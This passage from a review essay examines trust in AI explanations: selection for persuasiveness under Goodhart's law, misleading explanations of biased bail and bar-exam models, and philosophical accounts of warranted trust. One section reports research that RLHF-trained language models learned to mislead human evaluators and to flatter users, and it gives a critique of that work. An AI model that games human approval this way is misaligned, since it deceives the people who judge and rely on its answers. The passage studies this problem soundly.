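The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant's mistakes might mislead fewer people. But people usually ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, and often nobody tells them whether the answer was right.

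### Advisers who share a decision or a reason

When a question has no correct answer to check, people may have only the reasons to judge by. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose between AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They first measured each person's values with a questionnaire. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended turning down the promotion because being present is a way of caring for children. Another gave the same advice because it would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third, like the first, appealed to her love for her children, but recommended the promotion because the money would help her look after them.

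When people said which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, they chose the one that agreed with their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that agreed with both 31%, and the one that agreed only with their decision 29%. So people cared about the reasons, and agreeing with the advice wasn't enough to make them prefer an adviser. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a different view when it starts from something they care about.

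The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation meant to oppose their preference. The study also measured which adviser people liked, not whether the advice helped them.

One reason for caution is that the researchers wrote a fluent argument from each value to each decision for every dilemma. A person who likes an adviser's reasons therefore can't infer from them what it will recommend next time. When participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first, the adviser that matched only their reasons lost its lead. Participants declined all three advisers in 12% of cases when they could consult one, but in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

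## What happens when explanations are selected for being convincing

Most of the experiments so far tested how people judge explanations that researchers gave them. Outside a laboratory, somebody has usually chosen which explanations people see. A company that sells a sepsis alert might test several displays on doctors and ship the one they find most convincing. The confidence criterion then affects which explanations reach the ward, as well as how people grade them.

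A sign of quality can become less reliable once people use it to choose. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces this idea to Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but a coach who picked the tallest people in town would find that they played worse than expected.

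### The most convincing of ten

Suppose the company drafts ten explanations of the same sepsis score and ships the most persuasive one. We can measure each draft's persuasiveness and faithfulness in standard deviations above or below the average draft. We assume the two follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of 0.2, so more persuasive drafts tend to be slightly more faithful.

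The highest of ten values from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected faithfulness is a fifth of that:

expected faithfulness = 0.2 × 1.54 ≈ 0.31

The winner is therefore much more persuasive than the average draft but only a little more faithful, and the chance that it is less faithful than average is about 38%. Drafting more explanations widens the gap:

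| Drafts | Persuasiveness of the winner | Faithfulness of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |

Faithfulness still rises in each row, so on these assumptions the company does better than if it picked a draft at random. But the correlation between persuasiveness and faithfulness falls from 0.2 among all drafts to about 0.08 among the most persuasive tenth. A doctor who compares two drafts from that tenth therefore learns almost nothing about which is more faithful from which one convinces her more.

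Besides the invented figure of 0.2, the model assumes that the drafts are independent, that the company measures persuasiveness perfectly, and that nobody alters a draft after testing it. It also assumes that the link between persuasiveness and faithfulness is the same for extreme drafts as for ordinary ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied selection for extreme values of a measure, which they treat as the true goal plus an error. Here the error would be everything that makes an explanation convincing apart from its faithfulness, such as a famous university's name on the screen. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measure loses its value very slowly. If very large errors are much more common than that, choosing more strictly can make the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that this can then happen even with a measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, when people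 keep less than about the top half of the candidates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a case in which selection remains useful because extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

The result is worse if the company can make an explanation more persuasive by making it less accurate. Suppose the sepsis score depended partly on a doctor's order for a blood culture. A draft that leaves out the order would probably look better to doctors, who want to learn something new from the alert. If the drafts differ mainly in omissions like this, the correlation between persuasiveness and faithfulness is negative. At a correlation of −0.2, the most persuasive of ten drafts would be 0.31 standard deviations less faithful than average, and the most persuasive of 1,000 would be 0.65 less.

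A correlation that is positive at first can also stop being useful once people act on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

The company might also edit the winning draft. Suppose each edit raises its persuasiveness by 0.5 and lowers its faithfulness by 0.2. After two edits, the best of ten drafts would have a persuasiveness of 2.54 and a faithfulness of −0.09, making it slightly less faithful than a draft picked at random. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as they keep the changes that doctors like.

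### A bail model that used race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far different explanations could change people's trust in the same bad model. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

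Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Match with the model's predictions | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
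| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations predicted the model's decisions almost perfectly, just as the analyst's income rule predicted the decisions of the bank that used only postcodes. But a company that chose the explanation people trusted most would have picked the last one, which left out the model's two worst reasons and listed two respectable ones that the model didn't use.

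Hardly any of the students trusted the model when they saw race and gender in its explanations, so they could recognise a bad reason. That supports one premise of the argument that explanations give grounds for trust. But they couldn't tell when an explanation left a bad reason out, even after a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes.

Each group had only about ten people, and the students answered a single question about deploying the model instead of deciding real cases. Chance is unlikely to explain such large differences, but the exact percentages mean little.

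### Training on approval

Developers of language models select for approval on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports earlier findings that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

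In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether such training raises approval more than correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it worked.

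For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because they had found that people mostly used such tests to judge programs.

| Task | Increase in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
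|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Training had removed the kind of contradiction that made people rely less on wrong answers in Sunnie Kim's study.

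Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result and found serious problems, which weaken it as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the reward models for the reading task weren't given the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model that wrote the arguments was given shortened passages, and about 86% to 88% of these didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance to learn to be right.

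The critics then gave both models the full passages and made other changes, including switching to a newer language model. This time, accuracy rose with the predicted ratings, from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people, so they haven't shown that better training would have stopped the model from misleading readers.

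Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic, because people often judge answers without seeing everything relevant. The original experiment is weak evidence about training in which the judge can check the answer, but it is a reasonable picture of what could happen when the judge can't. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, but all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more common in their marketplace test.

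Giving the judge the full passage, as the critics propose, only partly helps when a model explains its own reasoning. The judge can check the argument but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Training could therefore still produce correct answers with excellent reasons that the model didn't use to reach them.

### True facts about a crude rule

An explanation can win undeserved trust even if everything in it is true. *Trust junk* is material in an explanation that raises trust but has no meaningful connection to how the model works. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed people true information about a model that used only race and gender in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*.

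The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everybody else would pass. On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this rule was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right more often, 94.8% of the time, because most of the Black men in the records had passed.

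Each of the 83 participants looked at eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The researchers divided them at random into three groups:

- The baseline group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background on the model, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed it.
- The second group, of 27, also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
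- The third group, of 28, saw all of this plus charts that compared the candidate with others, and short profiles of similar candidates.

The profiles showed whether the similar candidates had actually passed, not what the model had predicted for them. This made it harder to notice that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

| | Everything shown | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
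| Overreliance | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Average satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 |

Average trust in the model was 16.8 in the baseline group, 20.1 in the group that also saw accuracy statistics and 25.3 in the group that saw everything. Only the difference between the baseline group and the group that saw everything was statistically significant.

The extra information also seems to have made the discrimination harder to see. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments, a higher share than in either of the other groups. The baseline group also rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in both other groups. Nobody fully identified the rule, but the researchers credited three people with a partial understanding, including one who named race and family income.

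The groups were small, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger than the averages suggest. The groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the model on gender bias, overall bias or ethics. The experiment also didn't include a fair model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the extra information would have raised trust in a fair model even more.

The accuracy figure had some relevance too, since someone deciding whether to trust a model should want to know how often it is right. But participants saw the 93.7% without the 94.8% that would have shown how little it meant.

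Correll and colleagues varied how much information people saw, and did not select the displays for persuasiveness. But a designer who tried all three displays and kept the highest-rated one would have chosen the fullest, and people followed the discriminatory model most when they saw that display. In Kaufman's loan experiment, too, a busier display raised trust in a biased model.

### Honest explanations have to persuade too

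Persuasiveness is still useful, because a faithful explanation doesn't help patients if their doctor ignores it for being badly written. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem in a side experiment. When they trained the reading model on correctness alone, its answers improved, but its explanations were "generally not convincing" and readers tended to say they were unsure. A company therefore has good reason to test whether doctors find its explanation convincing, whether the explanation is honest or misleading.

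What separates the two is whether the explanation would have been just as convincing if it had been wrong. A company could test this by showing doctors faithful and unfaithful explanations in each format it is considering. Suppose it tests two formats with equal numbers of each:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations that convince doctors | 90% | 70% |
| Unfaithful explanations that convince doctors | 80% | 20% |
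| All explanations that convince doctors | 85% | 45% |
| Chance that a convincing explanation is faithful | 53% | 78% |

The confidence criterion favours format A because it convinces doctors nearly twice as often. But the last row shows that a doctor's conviction is much better evidence of faithfulness with format B. Detecting this difference requires testing bad explanations as well as good ones, so a company that measures only how convincing its own product is will miss it. In a study of more than 200 people, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that trust was nearly as high for persuasive explanations of wrong answers as for ordinary explanations of right ones.

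Misleading explanations can also become less convincing when readers can ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore several explanations of the bail model, and the students could look at how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are far too few to settle anything, but the result makes sense, because an explanation can hide a bad reason only if readers can't ask about it.

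A company can also screen drafts for faithfulness before choosing the most persuasive. In the example with ten drafts, suppose it discards the five least faithful, then ships the most persuasive of the rest. The winner's expected faithfulness rises from 0.31 to about 0.8, while its expected persuasiveness falls only from 1.54 to about 1.3. The loss in persuasiveness is small because the two qualities are only weakly related, so a convincing draft will usually remain among the five most faithful. However, the calculation assumes that the company can measure faithfulness without asking doctors how convinced they are.

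## What justifies relying on an explanation or a model

Measuring a doctor's confidence in an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation deserves it, and the same is true of confidence in the model itself. A company or hospital also needs to know what would make that confidence reasonable. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several answers, and they disagree mainly about whether a model's track record can justify relying on it when nobody knows how it works.

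### Trust that depends on the model

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust a model to do something in particular, such as diagnose correctly, treat men and women equally or keep records private. They call this a *contract*, and they call a model trustworthy if it can keep the contract. A model can be trustworthy under one contract and not under another.

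Even the claim that a model is right can be too vague, because its accuracy can differ between groups. Suppose a loan model predicts correctly for half of all applicants, no better than a coin flip. An explanation shows that the model is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed applicants, with equal numbers in each group. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer can now reasonably trust it with salaried applicants.

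On this account, trust also involves risk, so someone who loses nothing when a model is wrong isn't really trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues looked at a well-known collection of language tasks for testing explanations and found only two or three in which people would have something to lose and would need the model's help. By that standard, many of the online experiments described earlier barely measured trust.

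Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company with a large budget builds an accurate model with an attractive interface, and a doctor trusts the model because of the interface. She is correct that the model is good, but her trust is unwarranted because she would have trusted a bad model with the same interface. This standard is stricter than asking whether her confidence is a sign of quality. Attractive interfaces might well accompany good models for a while, but the correlation would weaken as soon as other companies learned that doctors judge models by their interfaces.

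The definition suggests an experiment:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse, for example by crippling it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes when the model's quality changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose doctors in a simulation rate their trust in a sepsis model at 5.5 out of 7. If researchers then swap in a much worse model behind the same screen and the rating after a week is 5.4, almost all of that trust came from something other than the model's quality. The students in Jones's study, who without feedback followed a consistently wrong assistant as readily as a right one, would have failed a test like this. Kaufman's participants, who trusted the fairer loan model more, would have done better.

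The experiment has to check that trust moves in the right direction and ends up at a sensible level, not just that it changes. Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) that trust can respond to a model's quality and still be far too high. For example, a doctor's confidence might fall from 95% to 93% when the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Taken literally, the definition even covers trust that rises when a model gets worse.

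### Judging the reasons or judging the results

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from a model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs, and that reasoning has to match what she already thinks good reasoning looks like. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can't have intrinsic trust in even a very simple model, because she doesn't know what good reasoning about the subject would be. But a user's expectations can be modest. If she knows only that the number of commas in a text shouldn't affect a decision, it is still useful for her to learn that it doesn't.

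*Extrinsic* trust comes from a model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has made correct diagnoses for years. It can come from experts who have examined the model, from results in actual use, or from test data with known answers. In each case the user is trusting the evaluation. If she relies on test data, the data must represent the cases she cares about, those cases must not have changed much since, and the score must measure what the contract promises.

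The Epic sepsis model's high score did not meet the last of these conditions because it was calculated over whole hospital stays, whereas doctors wanted a warning before they suspected sepsis themselves.

The confidence criterion relies on intrinsic trust. The experiments with heat maps and scrambled explanations show that the two requirements for intrinsic trust are hard to meet. Extrinsic trust doesn't have these requirements, so it is tempting to rely on extrinsic trust alone.

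### Aspirin and computational reliabilism

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises patients' moods. In both cases, doctors relied on evidence that the drug worked. London thinks hospitals should judge models the same way, by carefully testing how accurate they are and for which patients.

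His argument fits *reliabilism*, a broader theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her, even if she can't explain how vision works. *Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applied a version of this theory, called *computational reliabilism*, to computer simulations, which can involve far too many steps for anyone to check. In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI.

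People still need evidence that the process is reliable. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) looks for it outside the algorithm, in the methods and measurements its developers used, the skills of the experts involved and the standards of their research community. The paper argues that someone who judged an algorithm for labeling suspects as criminals or non-criminals by its transparency could end up justified in believing the label, whereas a reliabilist would reject the algorithm as unreliable.

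Durán and Jongsma were inconsistent in rejecting transparency. Ferrario and Loi quote them as saying both that more transparency "is not always necessary" and that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Ferrario and Loi think the first statement fits the theory better, which seems right.

*Trust in AI* makes the boldest claim, that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating whether to trust it. A contract concerns what a model does, and anyone who can run the model on any input can gather evidence about that without seeing inside it. Someone who could only read the model often couldn't work out what it does, because the behaviour of a complicated program is hard to predict from its code. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about possible bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct,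 not tried it".

The paper also cites pacemakers. Heart patients check their pulse after the operation, then gradually stop as they learn that the device works.

This argument has a gap, because running a model shows its answer but not whether the answer is right. A hospital can run a sepsis model on a million records and learn little about the model's accuracy unless someone knows which of those patients had sepsis. The patient with the pacemaker, by contrast, can find the right answer by taking her pulse.

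### Where a track record runs out

A model's track record also depends on conditions that may change. For example, the pneumonia models' rule about asthma would have become false if hospitals had acted on it and stopped giving asthmatic patients intensive care.

A reliabilist can reply that the models were reliable only under the old practice, so nobody was entitled to rely on them under a new one. That is correct, but it makes the theory harder to apply. Any process belongs to many types, and a reliabilist has to decide which one counts when calling the process reliable. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. The Epic model, for example, scored patients fairly reliably over a whole hospital stay, but barely better than guessing before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A hospital could not tell which of these mattered without some idea of what the model was doing.

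Rare cases cause a different difficulty. Suppose a test covers 10,000 patients, 20 of whom have sickle cell disease. If the model got all 20 wrong instead of right, its overall accuracy would drop by only 0.2 points. Even if it gets all 20 right, this is weak evidence that it can handle such patients:

chance of 20 right answers in a row = (1 − error rate)^20

A model that is wrong about 14% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of a perfect score on 20 of them.

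The hospital could look for more patients with sickle cell disease, but only if someone thought to check for it. Testers can't list everything that might go wrong, and they can miss even something as common as a full moon. Tesla's driving software once mistook one for an orange traffic light and slowed the car down on a motorway.

*Trust in AI* accepts that interpretability helps here, because a person who understands how a model works can imagine inputs that would make it fail, even without data on those inputs. The paper adds that this is especially useful for finding a model's limits, as it was with the asthma rule and the snow.

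Some goals are hard to turn into a test. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and Jacovi and colleagues note that no model can satisfy all of them. Someone might see that a loan model relies on postcodes, feel that this is unfair, and only later work out which definition it violates. *Trust in AI* also acknowledges this, but argues that developers should define what they want before they build a model.

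Someone rejected by a model may also want more than evidence that the model is usually right. Cheon, in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that developers have a duty, which other duties can outweigh, to make their algorithms explicable, partly so that the people affected by decisions can have warranted trust in them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also defends requirements beyond accuracy. The rejected southerner can't run the bank's model or see its test results. If she should have a chance to contest the bank's decision, the bank owes her the reason for it, however reliable its model is.

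London's view is about when doctors may rely on a model, so this duty doesn't refute it. Good evidence of reliability seems to be enough to justify relying on one, if it comes from the right cases. Explanations are useful because they can show which cases those are.

### The alien recipe machine

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an exchange about whether people can ever properly trust an AI that nobody can explain. Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that they can, because the kinds of trust that plausibly require an explanation are the wrong kinds to have in an AI, and the kinds that suit an AI don't require one.

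In the Australian radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (Philosopher's Zone, 2025), Baron gave the example of someone who trusts a friend to look after her cat. She may expect the friend to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. To know whether this trust is reasonable, she has to understand why the friend acts. But Baron finds it implausible that current AI systems have goodwill, so he thinks it would be a mistake to trust them in this way even if we could explain them perfectly.

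A more moderate kind of trust is to rely on something without constantly questioning it. Baron imagines a person who finds an alien object in a field and discovers that it is very good at suggesting recipes. After using it long enough, the person could reasonably rely on it, although nobody could explain how it works even in principle. Baron accepts that an explanation would make it easier to rely on the object, but denies that one is necessary.

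Ning Fan objected that an AI must be explainable to be trustworthy. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) reports Fan's claim that opaque AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust, but argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

Opacity leaves people unsure whether a system's past success will continue, but that alone can't disqualify the system, since people are opaque too. Peters (2024) makes this point in *Living with Uncertainty*, in a related dispute about science. Inkeri Koskinen had argued that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their work, and that nobody can take responsibility for an AI whose workings nobody knows. Peters replies that she overlooks the similarities between human and AI opacity. A laboratory can take responsibility for a colleague's measurements without knowing what goes on in his brain.

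The recipe machine is a very favourable example because its owner finds out every evening whether the recipe was good, a bad recipe only spoils a dinner, and the machine stays the same from one day to the next. A doctor with a sepsis alert has none of these advantages. If she gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, she may never learn whether the alert was right. Baron's argument requires a sound inductive basis, meaning enough relevant past experience to support a conclusion about the future, and an individual doctor will seldom have one. The hospital might have one if it records and checks the outcomes, but the doctor would then be trusting the hospital's evidence instead of her own experience.

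Baron also says that people partly decide whether to adopt an unquestioning attitude, and that they may adopt one because constant questioning would get in the way. That is a good practical reason to stop questioning a model, but it isn't evidence that the model is reliable. In the interview, he suggests that society might be better off if people insisted on understanding complex systems, even if that meant losing some efficiency.

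### Reliance and the "extra factor"

Part of the dispute is about what "trust" means. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, defines trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. People feel betrayed when a friend reveals their secret, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a light bulb, because they only relied on it.

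Relying on an AI raises the question already discussed, whether to justify that reliance through transparency or through computational reliabilism. Philosophers disagree about the extra factor that trust requires beyond reliance. Some deny that an AI can have this factor, so people can rely on an AI but not trust it. Others say that an AI has a minimal kind of agency, or that people who seem to trust an AI are actually trusting its designers.

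This matters for the confidence criterion because a questionnaire about trust can measure both parts. A chatbot that explains itself in a warm and modest tone might raise people's ratings by seeming to have goodwill, and the ratings would then be even weaker evidence about whether to rely on its answers.

Trusting a person doesn't prove that the person is reliable either. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Durán and Pozzi think her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she had never been to medical school. They could have found this out by checking with the medical school, but not from their confidence in her manner or her reasons, however strong.

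### Trust as relying without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi use a definition of trust that doesn't depend on feelings. To trust something is to rely on it with little or no monitoring. A doctor who accepts a model's alerts without checking them trusts it a great deal, whatever she writes in a questionnaire. The best kind of trust combines this with a justified belief that the model is trustworthy, and the belief has to be the reason she monitors less. They describe four doctors:

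| | Monitors little | Monitors closely |
|---|---|---|
| **Has good reason to think the model trustworthy** | A trained doctor who has used the model many times and knows its typical errors | A careful doctor who thinks it works well as long as someone supervises it |
| **Has no good reason** | An enthusiast who likes the screen or has heard colleagues praise the model | A sceptic who started the job a few days ago |

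Explanations therefore increase the kind of trust worth having only if they justify doctors in believing that a model is reliable and, for that reason, monitoring it less. Ferrario and Loi think current explanations justify neither. An explanation describes how a model reached an output but doesn't show how often the model is right. A doctor can use an explanation to spot a suspicious output, but checking outputs this way is a form of monitoring.

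They consider the objection that explanations help developers find and fix errors before a hospital buys the model. They agree, but say that the improved model's tested reliability is then what justifies the doctor's trust, whether its developers used explanations or some other method to improve it.

Their argument seems too quick in one respect, because an explanation could make monitoring cheaper. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts, 30 of them false, and can identify every false one by reviewing the patient's records for 20 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 2,000 minutes. If she instead spends two minutes on each explanation and fully reviews only the 30 alerts with the oddest reasons, she needs 800 minutes. Whether she is justified in doing so depends on which alerts have odd reasons:

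| | False alerts she reviews | False alerts she misses |
|---|---|---|
| Odd reasons mostly go with false alerts | 27 | 3 |
| Odd reasons are equally common for true and false alerts | 9 | 21 |

In the first case, the explanations let her monitor less. But she can't tell from reading them whether she is in that case. She needs evidence of how often odd reasons have gone with false alerts, which is a track record for the explanations.

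Ferrario and Loi think there is a stronger case that explanations increase a different kind of trust, the patient's trust in a doctor who uses an AI. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion. He hesitates because the AI is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. Then he sees from the explanation that the pixels that mattered most to the AI's prediction lie far from the lesion, and he follows his own judgement. If explanations help doctors catch errors like this, patients have more reason to trust the doctor and the AI together, because the doctor doesn't fully trust the AI.

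Jabbour's clinicians were in much the same position as the dermatologist, and their heat maps didn't keep the biased models from misleading them. Ferrario and Loi suggest that explanations can serve as a proxy for how reliable a doctor and an AI are together, because little data exists on this. But explanations are a good proxy only if they help doctors catch errors, and finding out whether they do requires the missing data.

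### Asking questions and ceasing to ask them

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (*Minds and Machines*, 2023) argues that hospitals are asking doctors for two incompatible things when they ask them to trust a model and also use its explanations. A doctor has to examine an explanation critically to get any benefit from it, but on C. Thi Nguyen's account, trusting something means no longer asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope, for example, doesn't inspect it halfway up the cliff. A doctor can't take both attitudes to the same alert at once, so the more she trusts the model, the less she will use its explanations.

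Even if the explanation were good and the trust well earned, the doctor would still stop reading the reasons. The reasons would remain on the screen, which would suggest to everyone else that someone was checking them. This problem is different from the one with the sense of understanding, which can end a person's inquiry too early.

A doctor could question a sepsis model before she starts trusting it, just as a climber inspects her rope on the ground. Inspection works for ropes because they wear out in familiar ways and climbers know when to inspect them again. But a sepsis model can get worse when a hospital changes how it records blood tests, and the doctor may not hear about it. She would need to check the model on a regular schedule or have an alarm that told her when to check it.

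Another option, which the paper itself suggests, is for different people to take the two attitudes. A hospital could have a small team examine explanations from hundreds of cases while the doctors on the ward rely on the alerts. The team would have to find problems quickly, because the doctors would no longer be looking for them.

A doctor could also limit her trust to certain cases. If trust always concerns a contract, she can stop questioning the model about otherwise healthy adults but keep questioning it about patients with rare blood disorders. This may be the most realistic reply, since people treat colleagues the same way. But she has to know where the model is weak, and she is more likely to learn that from test results than from reading one explanation at a time.

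Someone could also reject Nguyen's account and equate trust with appropriate reliance, as the paper notes much of the experimental literature does. A doctor can rely on a model appropriately while still questioning it. That removes the contradiction but not the practical difficulty, because a busy doctor who has seen 200 correct alerts will probably not read the reasons for the next one carefully. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, 2025) warns that people may respond similarly to language models. As the models get better at producing compelling but spurious explanations, people may simply trust the models instead of demanding genuine explanations.

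### The explanation needs a warrant too

Algorithms produce most explanations of AI outputs. Natarajan (2023) points out in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* that trust in an explanation is therefore desirable only if that trust, too, is warranted. This threatens a regress. If nobody may rely on an algorithm's output without an explanation, and the explanation is another algorithm's output, then that explanation needs another, and so on.

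Adding explanations would raise the chance that at least one is wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that three are all correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

An inherently interpretable model needs no second algorithm to explain it, because its own working is the explanation. A doctor who reads that a score added four points for high lactate knows what the model did without having to trust another program's report of it. She still has to judge whether four points is sensible, but people who could see a model's whole calculation of a flat's price followed it too closely when it was wrong.

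For other models, the obvious place for justification to end is a track record for the explanation method. Natarajan proposes that developers state when people can and can't trust their explanations, in effect giving each method a contract. For SHAP, developers might promise that the credits assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average one. They would warn a loan applicant not to use the credits to predict what would happen if she earned more.

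A reliabilist can argue that if a good track record justifies relying on an explanation, it should also justify relying on a model. Often it does, and then the explanation isn't needed for that purpose. But an explanation method may have been tested extensively even when the model has little track record with a particular group. A hospital may have seen only 20 patients with sickle cell disease, while researchers can test an explanation method on thousands of artificial models whose workings they know. If the method also works on the hospital's model, it could reveal how the model handles such patients before many of them arrive. The weakness of this argument is that a method that works on simple artificial models may not work on a complicated real one.

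Agreement between several explanation methods is weak grounds for relying on them if the methods share a weakness. Bilodeau's theorem shows that SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, so they could easily agree and both mislead. Perrin accepted that molecules exist when different measurements gave the same answer, but his measurements were independent.

Perhaps the regress should end with people. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) concludes that we should aim to make the whole social and technical context of an AI trustworthy, not just the AI. A patient can rely on a hospital that tests its models, publishes the results and answers for its mistakes, even if she understands none of the tests. The patients who trusted Alemi relied on an institution in this way and it failed them, so the regress can reasonably end with an institution only if somebody outside it can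 check its work.

An outsider can check what happened when a model was used. For example, a hospital can record whether the patients its model flagged turned out to have sepsis, and a bank can record whether a different postcode changes its decision. These observations can be mistaken, and they cover only what someone thought to check. But they don't depend on one algorithm's account of another, so people can use them as evidence without a further explanation.

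## Tests that do not depend on confidence

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people do a task. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) recommends this instead of asking people how much they trust a model. Everyone gets the same task and the model's output, but only a randomly chosen group also gets the explanation. If that group does no better than the others, there is no evidence that the explanation was useful for that task.

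An explanation can pass such a test. Davis and colleagues cite a study in which people identified tree species from pictures of leaves. People who saw only the model's answer did about as well as the model alone, which suggests they simply followed it. People who also saw an explanation did better than both the model alone and the people who saw only its answer.

The result depends on the task, because a rejected loan applicant, a doctor and a developer need explanations for different purposes.

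### Predicting what the model will do

*Simulatability* is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs. Researchers ask about new inputs, or about altered versions of an input that the person has already seen. To find out what the explanation adds, they compare predictions made with and without it, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does:

gain = share of outputs predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

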